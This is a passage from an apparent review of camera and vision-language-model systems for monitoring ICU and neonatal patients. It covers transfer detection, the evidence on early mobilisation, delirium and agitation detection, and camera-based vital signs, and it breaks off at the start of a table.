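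A rule that declares the patient alone when the average count over five images falls below two can fail after a single missed detection. If the nurse is still in the room but the detector misses them in one image, the counts are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the average is 1.8. A stricter rule could require fewer than two people in all five images. If the detector missed the nurse in 10% of images at random, 41% of five-image periods would contain at least one miss, but only 0.001% would contain five. In practice, misses tend to come together. A nurse who bends down behind the bed for ten seconds is missing from every image, so the stricter rule would fail too. It would also report the real departure at 14:02:40 about five seconds late.

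The rules in the example never establish that the patient sat up, because a box around a person does not show posture. A skeleton could show it, using a rule that compares the height of the shoulders with that of the hips. Visitors cause another error. If the nurse leaves while a relative is asleep in the chair, the count is still two, so the patient is not classed as "alone" even though nobody trained to help is present.

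The main advantage of this design is that people can trace its errors. A reviewer can open the image from 14:02:35, see that the nurse has no box, and know that the detector failed, not the rule. Adding a statement about people, beds or chairs takes only a new rule, but adding a new object takes new labelled images. The detector needs many labelled images. Gabriel and colleagues collected more than 40,000, and their training raised the F1 score for finding people from 0.41 for a standard detector to 0.91. A processor in the room can run the system. The rules can be published, but the detector's weights are fitted to hospital images.

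Zarar and colleagues' model learns its rules from examples. It gives each fact a confidence between 0 and 1 and multiplies these to get a rule's strength, using one minus the confidence where the rule requires a fact to be absent. In an invented example, the confidence is 0.9 for "rail down", 0.8 for "patient at the edge" and 0.1 for "caregiver near". The rule "rail down, patient at the edge and no caregiver" then has a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.65. If the confidence that a caregiver is near were 0.9, the strength would fall to 0.07. The researchers present such changes as a measure of how far risk would fall if help were present. However, these are changes in the model's output, and the patient's actual risk could change by a quite different amount.

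### A general model with a written prompt

For each minute of ICU video, Durante and colleagues send the vision-language model 60 images and a prompt that defines the 15 actions. The model returns its answers and a short summary of the minute. The definitions limit what the answers can record. For example, "changes body position in bed" covers both sitting up and lying down, so the record for that minute would not show which happened, or whether the nurse touched the patient before or after the change. The summary might include both details, but it is harder to count and check.

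This method is attractive because adding an event takes only a new sentence in the prompt. Without labelling any training video, a ward could ask whether the patient is alone at the end of the minute, but it would still need labelled clips to measure how often the answer was right.

Results have varied greatly with the model and the task. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025) covers videos of stroke patients and healthy people doing nine activities. Given eight images from each video, a small model named the right activity in 53.4% of videos, compared with 13.4% for always choosing the most common activity. A better prompt raised the small model's accuracy substantially but did not help larger models from the same family, so a hospital that changes its model should test its prompt again. In *EgoEMS* (2025), the best model without extra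 training identified 38.3% of the steps in emergency medical care. The newer models that Durante and colleagues tested did much better, but on a different task, using ICU video.

Guerriero and colleagues used 13 hours of simulated newborn resuscitation to compare a small vision-language model with a conventional video model trained on labelled clips. The video model had an average F1 score of 0.70. The vision-language model reached at most 0.54 with prompting alone, and it often described things that were not in the video. Adding details about the equipment to the prompt, such as what a ventilation mask looks like, made this worse.

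Computing is expensive because a large model has to process every minute, even when the patient is asleep. For their 280 patients, Durante and colleagues used a Gemini model that cost less than a tenth as much as the best one and had an F1 score of 62.2 instead of 68.6. They could publish their prompts and software because they fitted nothing to patient data. A reviewer can read the summary, open the minute in question and ask the model about it again. This helps to find errors, but the model's explanation is also generated text and may not give the real reason for its first answer.

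### Combining the approaches

Training can overcome much of a small general model's weakness. Guerriero and colleagues added a small set of adjustable weights to theirs and trained only these on labelled clips. The average F1 score rose to 0.91, and the score for suction reached 0.94, compared with 0.57 for the conventional model. Every clip had the same background and camera angle, so a real delivery room would be a harder test. Training also loses two advantages of prompting: the hospital must label video again, and if it trains on real patients, sharing the added weights raises the same problem as sharing any other trained model.

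A simpler sensor or detector can also trigger the large model. Patidar and colleagues used their simple sensors to detect changes in the signal and sent only those moments to a vision-language model, which reduced requests by 90%. In the bedside example, a detector could send a clip whenever the number of people in the room changed. The nurse's departure at 14:02:40 would trigger a request, but if the nurse had come in ten minutes earlier, the clip would have to start at least 30 seconds before the departure to include the patient sitting up.

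## Detecting when ICU patients are moved out of bed

Helping a patient to sit up, as the nurse does in the bedside example, is an early step in mobilisation. Muscle wastes rapidly in patients who spend more than two days on a ventilator. According to Hodgson, Bailey and colleagues (2022), about 40% of ICU patients develop ICU-acquired weakness, which has no plausible cause other than the critical illness. It is associated with longer hospital stays and a higher risk of death. Lying still probably contributes, but the illness also damages the muscle fibres, so exercise may not prevent all of the weakness. Many survivors have post-intensive care syndrome, a lasting mixture of physical, cognitive and psychological problems. Francesca Rinaldo, one of the researchers behind the LDS Hospital study, told Hansen (2019, *Computer vision technology could aid ICU care by spotting movement*) that getting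 patients moving can shorten delirium, reduce weakness and get patients off the ventilator sooner.

Charts record some kinds of mobilisation well. *Quantifying Mobility in the ICU* compared 30 patients' charts and readings from accelerometers they wore with 711.5 hours of clinician-labelled video. The intraclass correlation between charts and video, which is 1 when both give every patient the same value, was 0.89 for walking, 0.87 for turning in bed and 0.85 for sitting out of bed. However, the charts undercounted standing, transfers and the exercises that prepare a patient to walk. The accelerometers agreed closely with the video on time spent upright (0.92) but overestimated walking time. A camera therefore adds little if the aim is only to record who walked, but it could add more for recording transfers and how long each activity takes.

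### Trials of early mobilisation

The first trials were encouraging. *Intensive versus standard physical rehabilitation therapy in the critically ill (EPICC)* describes a 2009 trial by Schweickert and colleagues in which early physical and occupational therapy led to better function at discharge, shorter delirium and more days without a ventilator. *Improving Outcomes in Survivors of Sepsis* describes a later single-centre trial of 200 ventilated patients. After a year, 24% of patients mobilised early had cognitive impairment, compared with 43% of those given usual care.

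In the much larger TEAM trial, published in 2022, Hodgson and colleagues randomly assigned 750 ventilated adults at 49 hospitals in six countries to usual care or to lighter sedation and daily physiotherapy. In each session, physiotherapists aimed for the highest level of activity that was safe for the patient. Patients in the programme were active for an average of 20.8 minutes a day, compared with 8.8 minutes in usual care, and typically stood after three days instead of five. At six months, the median number of days alive and out of hospital was 143 in the programme and 145 in usual care. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 10 days fewer to 6 days more, which excludes the seven-day gain the trial was designed to detect.

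Problems that mobilisation may have caused, such as abnormal heart rhythms and low oxygen, affected 9.2% of patients in TEAM's mobilisation programme and 4.1% in usual care. Rinaldo had called mobilisation protocols "very safe" in 2019, and pooled results are still less worrying than TEAM's. *Early mobilization in neurocritical care as a threshold-regulated intervention* summarises a 2024 review of 67 trials by Paton and colleagues, in which adverse events were 1.09 times as frequent with mobilisation as with usual care. The 95% interval, 0.69 to 1.74, includes a substantial increase.

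Usual-care patients in TEAM were also getting up, so the trial compared more mobilisation with less and does not show that leaving patients in bed is harmless. *Effect of Enhanced Versus Usual Mobilization Activities in Critically Ill Adults* (2025) pooled 59 trials with 8,462 patients, all comparing extra mobilisation with usual care that included some. Extra mobilisation reduced the risk of ICU-acquired weakness by 21% and shortened ventilation by about a day, both with moderate certainty. It also shortened delirium by 1.3 days, with low certainty. The reviewers suggest that starting early may matter more than doing more. *Safety and efficacy of add-on robotic therapy for early mobilization* cites reviews that favour starting within about 72 hours, but also a trial by Morris and colleagues that started within a day and found no benefit.

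Healio (2024) reports a trial in which ventilated patients who cycled in bed in addition to usual physiotherapy had similar physical function after leaving the ICU to those who had physiotherapy alone. In the US guideline update, *A Focused Update to the Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Lewis, Balas and Stollings (2025) suggest more mobilisation than a unit usually provides, but say that the right frequency, intensity and duration are not established. A unit can follow this advice only if it knows how much mobilisation it usually provides.

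Poor measurement may be one reason why the right dose is unknown. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dose reporting and dose-stratified effects of early mobilization*, reviewed 31 trials in ventilated patients and noted that many studies record only the highest level of activity a patient reached, not how often or for how long. They had to devise their own categories, with two or more sessions a day counting as a high dose and less than 20 minutes of activity a day as a low one. Two eight-minute sessions would therefore meet both definitions. They classified TEAM as high-dose although its patients averaged less than a minute above the low-dose limit. Higher doses were associated with larger gains in daily functioning, but moderate doses were associated with the largest reduction in weakness. These findings are weak evidence about dose because they come from comparisons between different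 trials, most of them unblinded.

The best dose may also differ between patients. *Individualised treatment effects of enhanced early mobilisation in mechanically ventilated patients* (Hodgson, Spicer and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained on half of the TEAM hospitals to rank 342 patients from the other half by predicted benefit. In the third predicted to benefit most, 11.3% of patients given enhanced early mobilisation died within six months, compared with 19.7% of those given usual care. In the third predicted to benefit least, the figures were 35.0% and 20.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but the trend across the three groups was (p = 0.006). Patients predicted to be harmed were more often deeply sedated, diabetic or on drugs to raise their blood pressure.

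Extra mobilisation is also not clearly worth its cost. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Early Active Mobilization During Mechanical Ventilation in the ICU*, Higgins, Lee and colleagues found that the TEAM programme took significantly more staff hours and had less than a 50% chance of being cost-effective, even if a health system would pay $200,000 for a year of life in full health.

A ward therefore has little reason to treat a rising number of transfers as better care. Automatic measurement is easier to justify in research, where it could show what the patients in each group of a trial actually did. Studies of dose would need it to record minutes of activity and how much of the work the patient did, as well as transfers.

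### A mobility level from one ICU room

In *Process Monitoring in the Intensive Care Unit*, Shrock, Saria and colleagues (2016) tracked everyone in video from one occupied ICU room and estimated the highest level of mobility that the patient reached. Agreement with clinicians was 0.86 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Ma and colleagues reported the same figure in the 2017 study that Yeung and colleagues built on. The two papers share authors, so they are probably not independent evidence.

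Ma and colleagues put three Kinect sensors, which record colour and depth, in a surgical ICU room. They reduced an 11-point mobility scale to four levels: no activity in bed, activity in bed, activity out of bed and walking. They developed the software on 26 video segments from three patients and tested it on 83 segments from five others. Most disagreements between the software and the three physicians who labelled the segments were over the two lowest levels, because the software was more sensitive to movement. With only five test patients, the 95% interval for kappa, a measure of agreement, ran from 0.72 to 1.00.

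In a further test on five patients, the sensor agreed with physicians and nurses for 94.2% of minutes but only 81.4% of hours. One likely reason is that when an hour is scored by its highest mobility level, a single misjudged minute can change the result for the whole hour. Recording only the highest level also gives the same result for a patient who stands once for ten seconds and one who stands ten times in a day. Zhou and colleagues criticise trials for the same shortcoming.

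### Seven rooms at LDS Hospital

Yeung and colleagues wanted to identify the type, duration and staffing of each transfer. Their 563 labelled events, recorded between August and October 2017, consisted of 154 exits from bed, 182 returns to bed, 112 exits from a chair and 115 moves into one. They randomly chose 379 events, with the surrounding frames, for training and kept the other 184 for testing. Each of the six models had an 18-layer image network and a two-layer recurrent part.

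The area under the curve averaged 0.938. Mean sensitivity was 87.2% and mean specificity was 89.2%, but results differed considerably among the four activities. The table shows each activity separately, first with training on patients alone and then with simulated events added.

| Activity | Test events | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mean duration, labelled | Mean duration, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
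| Out of bed | 48 | 93.3% → 93.3% | 85.5% → 92.9% | 13.5 s | 11.4 s |
| Into bed | 64 | 84.9% → 90.8% | 90.8% → 92.5% | 10.4 s | 9.5 s |
| Out of chair | 32 | 77.3% → 82.9% | 80.4% → 87.3% | 2.7 s | 3.5 s |
| Into chair | 40 | 76.2% → 81.7% | 81.1% → 84.2% | 3.1 s | 4.0 s |

The model did better on bed transfers than on chair transfers, which Yeung and colleagues attribute to chair transfers being shorter. It underestimated the average duration of bed exits by 16% and overestimated that of chair transfers by about 30%. These errors partly cancel in the average over all events, which was 7.6 seconds for the model and 9.0 seconds for the labels. The detected times therefore understate the difference in duration between bed exits and chair transfers.

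The model had the right activity and a duration within 15% of the label for 58.1% of events. This share rose to 68.7% when the researchers allowed an error of 25%, and to 82.0% at 50%. The 15% limit is strict for short events, allowing an error of only 0.4 seconds, or about two frames, for an average chair exit. But even at the 50% limit, the model had the wrong activity or a duration error of more than 50% for nearly one event in five.

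None of these figures covers the unlabelled hours between events.

### Counting the helpers

A separate detector found the people in each frame. Yeung and colleagues trained it on 1,379 frames with a hand-drawn box around every person, and it reached an average precision of 0.66. To count the helpers, they smoothed the detections, took the largest number of people seen at any time during an event and subtracted one for the patient. A visitor, or a nurse who came in to check a pump, could count as a helper.

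| Actual helpers | Share of events | Counted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 75% |
| One | 51% | 74% |
| Two | 32% | 62% |
| Three | 10% | 60% |

The system's overall accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 51% for a program that always answered "one helper". In a quarter of the events in which the patient moved alone, the system reported help that was not there, which is a serious error for a ward trying to prevent falls. It identified 78% of the transfers that needed at least two helpers.

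Yeung and colleagues expected that their error rates would not prevent researchers from finding broad clinical trends. That is plausible for counts of transfers but less so for counts of helpers. The sickest patients probably need the most help, and extra helpers block the sensor's view, so the helper count is likely to be least accurate for the patients whose staffing matters most.

The researchers also proposed using the system to estimate the cost of care. The labelled transfers lasted nine seconds on average and exclude the time staff spend arranging tubes and lines beforehand. Multiplying the number of helpers by the length of each transfer would therefore greatly underestimate staff hours, which Higgins and colleagues found to be significantly higher with extra mobilisation.

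### Simulated transfers in the training data

The 318 transfers that clinicians acted out increased the number of training events by 84%. Sensitivity improved, and mean specificity rose from 84.4% to 89.2%, so the share of frames wrongly flagged fell by almost a third. Bed exits had the largest gain in specificity but none in sensitivity, while returns to bed and both chair transfers improved on both measures.

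The study does not show whether a simulated event improves the model as much as a real one, because the researchers did not train a comparison model with 318 more patient events. Staff also acted out some of the transfers in two of the seven rooms that supplied the test data, so part of the gain could come from extra views of those rooms. A hospital repeating the method should record its simulations in the rooms where it will use the system.

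### What the study left out

The researchers did not look at clinical data or count the patients, because they did not need either to test the model. The same patient could therefore appear in both the training and the test events. If a patient got up several times during a stay, the model could be tested on the same body, bed position and equipment it was trained on. Ma and colleagues avoided this by testing on patients who were not in the training data.

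Without clinical data, the study also could not relate mobilisation to recovery. Yeung and colleagues acknowledged that they had no evidence from a substantially different environment, but expected that a limited number of new labelled examples would adapt the model to another hospital. Hansen reported in 2019 that the team planned to adapt the model in this way and to compare the transfers with days of delirium, days on a ventilator and function at discharge.

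Such a comparison would be hard to interpret even with perfect detection, since patients who are recovering get out of bed more. *Early sitting within 72 hours in the intensive care unit*, a 2026 study that followed patients at several centres, found that early sitting was not associated with death or functional decline at three months. It did find associations with later cognitive and functional problems and with readmission, but according to the paper, these might arise because staff chose stable patients to sit up.

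The four activities also capture only part of mobilisation. Exercising in bed, or standing at the bedside and sitting back down, may not register as any of them. The labels do not distinguish a patient who stands up and steps to the chair from one whom staff lift into it, although only the first is doing much exercise. Most of the extra 12 minutes a day in the TEAM programme would fall outside the transfers.

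### Postures and visits at the University of Florida

Siegel, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Computer Vision in the Intensive Care Unit (ICU)*, tried to measure posture over longer periods. They recorded depth video of 44 patients at one image per second and trained a detector on 30,840 labelled images. They divided the patients into five groups and tested the detector on each group after training it only on the other four.

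The detector found 83% of standing people, with a precision of 90%, and 74% of people lying in bed, with a precision of 79%. The results for lying were probably worse because thick covers hid the body. The share of people found had a standard deviation of 18 to 21 percentage points across the five test groups for the two postures, so results for a new group of patients could be much worse than the average. The annotators also labelled people sitting on the bed, people sitting in a chair and patients being helped to move, but Siegel and colleagues report results only for lying and standing.

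Davoudi and colleagues measured mobility as the share of images in which their detector found someone lying in bed. They could assume that this person was the patient, but the system could not tell a standing patient from a nurse. They note that Yeung's system avoided this problem by recognising the transfer without first identifying the patient. In Florida, the average share was between 89% and 96% and did not differ significantly by pain, delirium or severity of illness. The detector had missed about a quarter of the people lying in bed in tests, so the remaining 4% to 11% of images could be missed detections rather than patients out of bed.

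The researchers also counted the people in the room, including the patient. The average was 1.76 before assessments that found delirium and 1.56 before those that did not, and 1.68 when patients were unstable and 1.52 when they were stable. Patients reported slightly less pain when more people were present. Siegel and colleagues describe the patterns as consistent by day and night, but their figures show no significant difference for pain or delirium at night. Their statistical test also treated 2,299 pain scores from at most 44 patients as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The manuscript still contains a drafting note to mention a correction for multiple tests.

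Siegel and colleagues suggest that visits may disturb patients' sleep, but acknowledge that they cannot show cause and effect. Their definition of "unstable" includes patients receiving ventilation, continuous dialysis or large transfusions, and these treatments bring staff into the room. The detector could not tell staff from relatives. The count included only people lying or standing, so it probably missed many relatives in chairs. *Clinician and Visitor Activity Patterns in an Intensive Care Unit Room* describes a model that distinguishes clinicians from visitors, and includes a preliminary comparison with delirium.

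### Recent work and hospital use

The most recent adult ICU study, by Durante and colleagues, covers patient movement more broadly, including leg movements related to mobility. Its yes-or-no answers for each minute can show how active a patient was from hour to hour, but they cannot be used to time a three-second chair exit or separate two transfers within the same minute.

No hospital appears to have published results from using camera counts of transfers in routine care. Stanford Medicine's *Intensive Care Unit Clinical Pathway Support* describes an automatic daily list of ICU activities as a goal, while nurses still log them by hand.

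To measure mobilisation now, a hospital could combine chart records of walking and sitting out of bed with accelerometer records of time spent upright. Both agreed closely with labelled video, and neither needs a camera in the room. But the accelerometer has to stay on the patient, and the two together would still undercount transfers and would not show how many staff each transfer took.

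## Following movement and bedside care over a whole ICU stay

A patient who gets out of bed and back twice a day spends less than a minute in the transfers, based on the average durations Yeung and colleagues measured. A log of transfers leaves out the rest of the day, when the patient may lie still, reach for a cup, pull at a tube or talk to a nurse. Delirium and agitation appear mostly in this ordinary behaviour and can come and go between a nurse's checks. Some researchers have therefore moved from detecting single events to summarising days of behaviour.

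### From one-minute clips to a record of the stay

For TRACER, Durante and colleagues recorded eight rooms in the cardiovascular and medical ICUs at Stanford Hospital between August 2021 and June 2025, with two cameras in each room. The median stay was 3.3 days, and no current model can process that much video at once. The Gemini models accept about a million tokens (small units of text or image) at a time, while one day of detailed video from both cameras comes to about 57 million. The researchers therefore condensed the video in steps and kept the original for checking.

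The vision-language model first records 15 actions minute by minute and writes a short caption for each clip. Four involve another person, such as a clinician touching the patient or handing over an object. The other 11 are movements of the patient's arms, trunk, head and legs.

After each hour, a language model receives the 60 one-minute records, the captions and a list of the medicines staff gave in that hour. It writes a report with sections on movement, contact with staff, notable moments and medication, and must give a time for every event. The prompt forbids inferring pain, sedation or causes, so the model may record that the patient moved while a sedative was running, but not that the dose was too low.

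When a clinician asks a question, another language model, called the agent, searches this material. It can count actions over any period, open hourly reports and look up medicines or nursing measurements. It can also send a chosen minute of video back to the vision-language model with a new question. In one test question, the agent must find when a patient used a smartphone in bed with no staff in the room, and which medicine the patient received within the next 45 minutes. The agent could search the minute records for a handheld object without staff contact, check a likely minute on the video and then look up the medicines. It can make at most 25 such requests before answering.

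Errors in the minute-by-minute records carry over into any analysis that uses them. The best model was 84.8% accurate but found only 61.0% of the actions in the test clips. The model used on the 280 patients, which needs less computing power, found 53.3%, and 74.5% of its detections were correct. If a patient moved an arm in 20 separate minutes of an hour, at these rates it would detect about 11 of them and add three or four false ones.

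Durante and colleagues also checked ten hourly reports, which contained 153 verifiable statements. The minute records and medication log supported 84% of them. Half of the errors were times that only partly matched the minute records. More worryingly, three of the ten reports stated that staff had given no medicine in an hour when the log showed that they had. When a report did name a medicine, the drug, dose, route and time were always right. Reviewers should therefore distrust statements that nothing happened more than statements that something did. The check did not cover events that the reports left out. It also compared the reports with the minute records instead of the video, so a statement could pass even if the vision-language model had misjudged the minute.

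### Answering questions about a stay

To test the whole system, the researchers wrote 144 multiple-choice questions about 264 hours of video and records from two patients. Nearly all had five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, TRACER answered 76.9% correctly. The same model answered 39.3% correctly without any patient data, because some answers were still more plausible than others after the researchers had rewritten or dropped the questions that were easiest to guess.

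| Evidence needed | Questions | Correct without patient data | Correct with TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes of video | 33 | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| 5 to 30 minutes of video | 16 | 32.5% | 75.0% |
| More than 30 minutes of video | 61 | 51.4% | 80.7% |
| Clinical record only | 26 | 21.5% | 99.2% |
| Video and record | 8 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| All questions | 144 | 39.3% | 76.9% |

The hardest questions were about short events, such as which object a nurse removed from the patient or which kind of scan staff performed at the bedside, even though most of these questions gave the exact time. The agent usually looked in the right place, but the vision-language model often misjudged what the video showed. Among the video questions, those about long periods had the highest score, but they were also the easiest to guess.

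The researchers also tested whether the condensed records helped. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, TRACER answered 61.0% of the questions correctly. The same model answered 49.3% when given the clinical record and 475 images spread evenly over the stay. The 95% interval for the difference was 4.4 to 18.9 percentage points, but it reflects only the choice of questions, not variation between patients. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.5% on one patient's stay and 68.9% on the other's, so the score for a third patient could be quite different.

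Durante and colleagues then gave the agent its tools one group at a time and averaged the results over three models. With the minute records alone, the agents answered 43.7% of questions correctly. Adding the hourly reports raised this by 3.9 points, access to the clinical record by another 13.5, and the ability to re-examine the video by 4.2. The hourly reports added little, so a hospital interested mainly in counts could do without them. The open-weight model Gemma-4 31B scored 67.9% as the agent when a Gemini model analysed the video. A hospital that must keep all processing on its own computers is therefore limited more by the model that interprets the video than by the one that searches the records.

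### Purposeful activity and delirium

The comparison of 280 patients used only the minute records. Nurses had tested the patients for delirium with the CAM-ICU, a short bedside test of attention and thinking, and the 53 patients with any positive test during their stay formed the delirium group. The researchers defined purposeful activity as using a non-medical object, exchanging an object with someone, gesturing, or moving the legs to stand, walk or transfer. The median was 5.3% of observed minutes in the delirium group, equivalent to about 76 minutes a day, and 14.6% in the other group, equivalent to about 210 minutes a day.

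The model detected object use 0.41 times as often in the delirium group as in the other patients, and standing, walking or transferring 0.46 times as often. It also detected grabbing of medical equipment 0.67 times as often, although pulling at lines is a familiar sign of delirium. These results fit hypoactive delirium, in which patients move little. It is the most common form in the ICU and the one staff most often miss.

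Several other differences between the groups could reduce movement:

- **Sedation.** Staff recorded deep sedation in 5.0% of assessments in the delirium group and 2.0% in the other. Even if deeply sedated patients never did anything purposeful, this would reduce the group's activity by only about 3%. Over all observed minutes, the rate of purposeful activity was half as high (8.0% compared with 16.1%). Lighter sedation could explain more of the gap, and the researchers did not adjust for it.
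- **Severity of illness.** Similar shares of the two groups had been on a ventilator (58.5% and 55.5%), but this is a crude measure of severity. A very weak patient will handle fewer objects with or without delirium.
- **Blocked views.** A clinician was touching the patient in a median of 42.3% of minutes in the delirium group and 34.9% in the other. If staff had hidden all purposeful activity in those minutes, the detected rate would be only about 11% lower in the delirium group.
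- **Length of stay.** Patients with delirium stayed for a median of 4.6 days, compared with 3.1. A longer stay allows more tests, and so more chances of a positive one. Giving each patient equal weight, however long the stay, hardly changed the largest differences.

Sedation deep enough to be detected and blocked views are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference. Severity of illness could still plausibly explain a large part of it.

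A patient who tested positive for delirium on one day counts as delirious for the whole stay, including the days before the delirium began and after it cleared. The comparison group probably also contains patients whose delirium nobody detected. *Harnessing the Power of Technology to Transform Delirium Severity Measurement* (Raghu, Nalaie and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that up to half of ventilated ICU patients develop delirium and that routine care misses up to 70% of cases. Only 19% of the Stanford patients had a positive test, although more than half had been on a ventilator. Both errors would tend to make the groups look more alike, so the real difference could be larger. But if staff tested withdrawn patients more often or more carefully, the real difference could be smaller.

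A clear difference between groups is still a weak basis for judging one patient. The published test statistic implies an AUC of only about 0.75 for telling the two groups apart by purposeful activity. That figure uses the whole stay, including the time after the positive test, whereas a warning system would have only the earlier hours. The 280 patients were also a selected 11% of the 2,617 considered. All 280 came from one hospital, stayed for between one day and two weeks, and had received a sedative or painkiller. Durante and colleagues present the result as a source of hypotheses. A stronger study would compare days with positive and negative tests in the same patient. This would remove differences such as age and underlying illness, although sedation could still change from day to day.

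### Delirium and agitation in other studies

In a study at the Mayo Clinic, Raghu and colleagues record video of ICU patients aged 50 or older for at least 72 hours, or until discharge or death if sooner. Trained staff assess the severity of delirium four times a day, mark the time of each assessment on the video, and record behaviour such as eye and limb movements. The researchers plan to enrol 400 patients and then run a pilot trial with 30. By March 2025 they had enrolled 150, or 23% of those they approached, and had no results on accuracy. They cite an earlier pilot that found differences in facial expression, head movement and posture between four patients with delirium and eight without, which is far too few to build a reliable model.

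In *Video-based detection of Delirium in hospitalized adults*, Mendu, Tesh and colleagues (2026) filmed patients on general wards at Massachusetts General Hospital while staff tested them for delirium. They analysed 109 videos of 50 patients, with a median length of about three minutes. Software located points on the face and limbs, and the researchers used these to calculate 232 measures, such as variation in blink length. Their best model had an AUC of 0.79, a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 78%. Delirium was present in only 18% of the videos, so 42% of the model's positive results were correct.

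These results apply to a patient who is answering a clinician's questions. Mendu and colleagues acknowledge that in unstructured recordings, video alone might not distinguish a sleeping patient from one with hypoactive delirium. The same difficulty affects the Stanford comparison, which covers nights as well as days. The ward study also excluded 83 videos: 40 from an epilepsy unit where head wraps covered part of the face, 40 because the patients wore masks and three because of file errors. In an ICU, oxygen masks would often cover part of the face too.

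In *Risk Stratification for ICU Delirium using Pervasive Ambient Sensing Information* (2026), Zhang, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues recorded only sound and light levels in the rooms of 309 ICU patients in Florida, for up to seven days each. A network trained on the sound levels predicted delirium with an AUC of 0.80. This was the best result from several time windows, tested on only 62 patients, so the figure is probably too high. Noisier rooms may also simply be those of sicker patients, who need more staff and equipment. Even so, a camera system ought to be compared with a sound meter, which is cheaper and records no images.

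Agitation should be easier to see than hypoactive delirium because the patient moves more. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Research progress in agitation early warning monitoring and new technologies*, reviewed 36 articles, mostly small, retrospective, single-centre studies. Nurses usually score agitation on the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS), which runs from −5 for a patient who cannot be roused to +4 for a combative one. These scores are intermittent and partly subjective. One survey in the review found that only 29.3% of patients had a standardised assessment within a day of entering the ICU.

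The review cites an accuracy of 92% for detecting agitation from video, a figure from *An automated ICU agitation monitoring system for video streaming* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded 150 patients in Taichung, Taiwan, for about eight minutes each, excluded deeply sedated patients and analysed 61. Only four of the 61 had a RASS score of 2, the level at which the researchers considered a patient to need attention, and none scored higher. They also discarded clips in which staff activity or camera shake lasted more than ten seconds, although both would occur in routine use.

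In their comparison of methods, two models both had an accuracy of 92%, but one found 92% of the clips that needed attention and the other only 60%, which shows again that accuracy can mislead. The better model analysed movement over 30 seconds and the other judged two seconds at a time, so their tasks also differed somewhat. The Taichung team later developed a second model that uses ordinary chart data, which they offer in *Predicting Agitation-Sedation Levels in Intensive Care Unit Patients* as an alternative where installing cameras and fitting them into the ward's work is not feasible.

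### Handling newborns in intensive care

In neonatal intensive care, the main interest is often what staff do to the patient. *Deep learning to quantify care manipulation activities in neonatal intensive care units* (Majeedi, McAdams and colleagues, 2024) reports that premature babies undergo an average of 23 acute stressful events a day during their first four weeks. Nurses can estimate a baby's total exposure with a stress scale, but this requires someone to count the procedures. Bogdanov and Green cite estimates that nurses handle each baby 35 to 45 times in a 12-hour shift and leave up to 60% of routine care undocumented.

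Majeedi and colleagues recorded 289 hours of video from 27 babies in two units and trained a model to find nappy changes, tube feeding and patting. At a temporal overlap of at least 0.5, its precision was 81.7% and its sensitivity 73.9%. At these rates, the model reported about 90% as many activities as people labelled, because false detections offset some of the missed ones. This explains how its totals for duration and frequency could match the human totals to within 13.8%. The totals are therefore more reliable than the list of individual activities, which matters if a nurse wants to know whether a particular feed took place.

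The model did worse on activities shorter than 30 seconds or longer than six minutes. Part of the baby was often out of view during the short ones, and the long ones contained interruptions. Most false detections came from inaccurate start and end times.

The researchers also combined the video with heart rate and oxygen readings from the bedside monitor. During nappy changes, the average heart rate rose by 6.2 beats per minute using the model's timings and 5.6 using the human ones. Feeding and patting produced no clear change. The rise is not a direct measure of stress, because a baby's heart also beats faster when the baby moves. The results for individual babies were less certain, because only 36 activities came with a change of at least 15% in heart rate or oxygen level, and the model's sensitivity for these varied widely between test groups.

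Researchers can request access to Bogdanov and Green's 4,144 clips of care on a manikin, whereas Majeedi and colleagues' video is private. Each manikin clip lasts three to 40 seconds and contains one complete activity, so a model only has to name it. Majeedi's model also had to find the activities in continuous video, where most of the time nothing on its list was happening. Eight cameras surrounded the manikin, and views of the same performance from different angles could appear in both the training and the test clips. The clips also show no moving baby or overlapping care. These are all reasons not to rely on the 94% accuracy.

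### Vital signs from a camera

Majeedi and colleagues took the heart rate from a wired monitor, but a camera can also estimate it. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, and software can find the rhythm of these changes in video of the face. The software estimates breathing from the movement of the chest.

Cramer, van Esch and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit*, tested camera measurement of heart rate and breathing rate on 35 adults in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. A colour camera at the foot of the bed recorded each patient for up to about 24 hours, 683.6 hours in total. About 67% of the recording was usable after the researchers excluded periods when the patient was out of view, the room was too dark or someone had switched off the camera for privacy. In the usable time, 81.9% of heart-rate readings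 were within five beats per minute of the bedside monitor, and 63.5% of breathing readings were within three breaths per minute. Over the whole recording, the camera therefore gave a heart rate within these limits about 55% of the time and a breathing rate within them about 43% of the time.

Some heart-rate errors were large. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences from the monitor, ran from 34 beats per minute too low to 38 too high. The researchers argue that most heart-rate errors would not affect treatment, since 99.3% fell into the two least serious categories of their error scale. The argument is weaker for breathing, because about 9% of readings either missed an abnormal rate or confused a very slow rate with a fast one.

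Heart-rate readings were less accurate when patients moved, had a fast or irregular heartbeat, or received noradrenaline, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. These conditions are common in patients who are getting worse. All 35 patients had light skin, so the study did not test accuracy on darker skin, where the colour signal may be weaker.

Discarding poor readings improves accuracy but leaves longer gaps. In an earlier study of 15 ICU patients that Cramer and colleagues cite, the limits of agreement for heart rate ranged from only about 6 beats per minute too low to 3 too high, but the researchers had discarded 46.8% of the heart-rate data. In *Clinical validation of non-contact vital signs in an emergency department setting*, Padaki, Zarzour and colleagues (2026) report errors of less than two beats or breaths per minute for 111 people in a Texas hospital. They tested separate measurements,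 which is easier than following a patient through the day and night.

A depth camera can measure breathing in the dark and through a blanket. In *Camera-based respiratory rate monitoring in unmodified neonatal intensive care*, Grafton, Thomson and colleagues (2026) used one to record 20 premature babies in Cambridge, England, for about 24 hours each. They did not change the babies' care, and staff and parents moved the camera when they needed to.

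| Study | Measurement | Share usable | Accuracy when usable |
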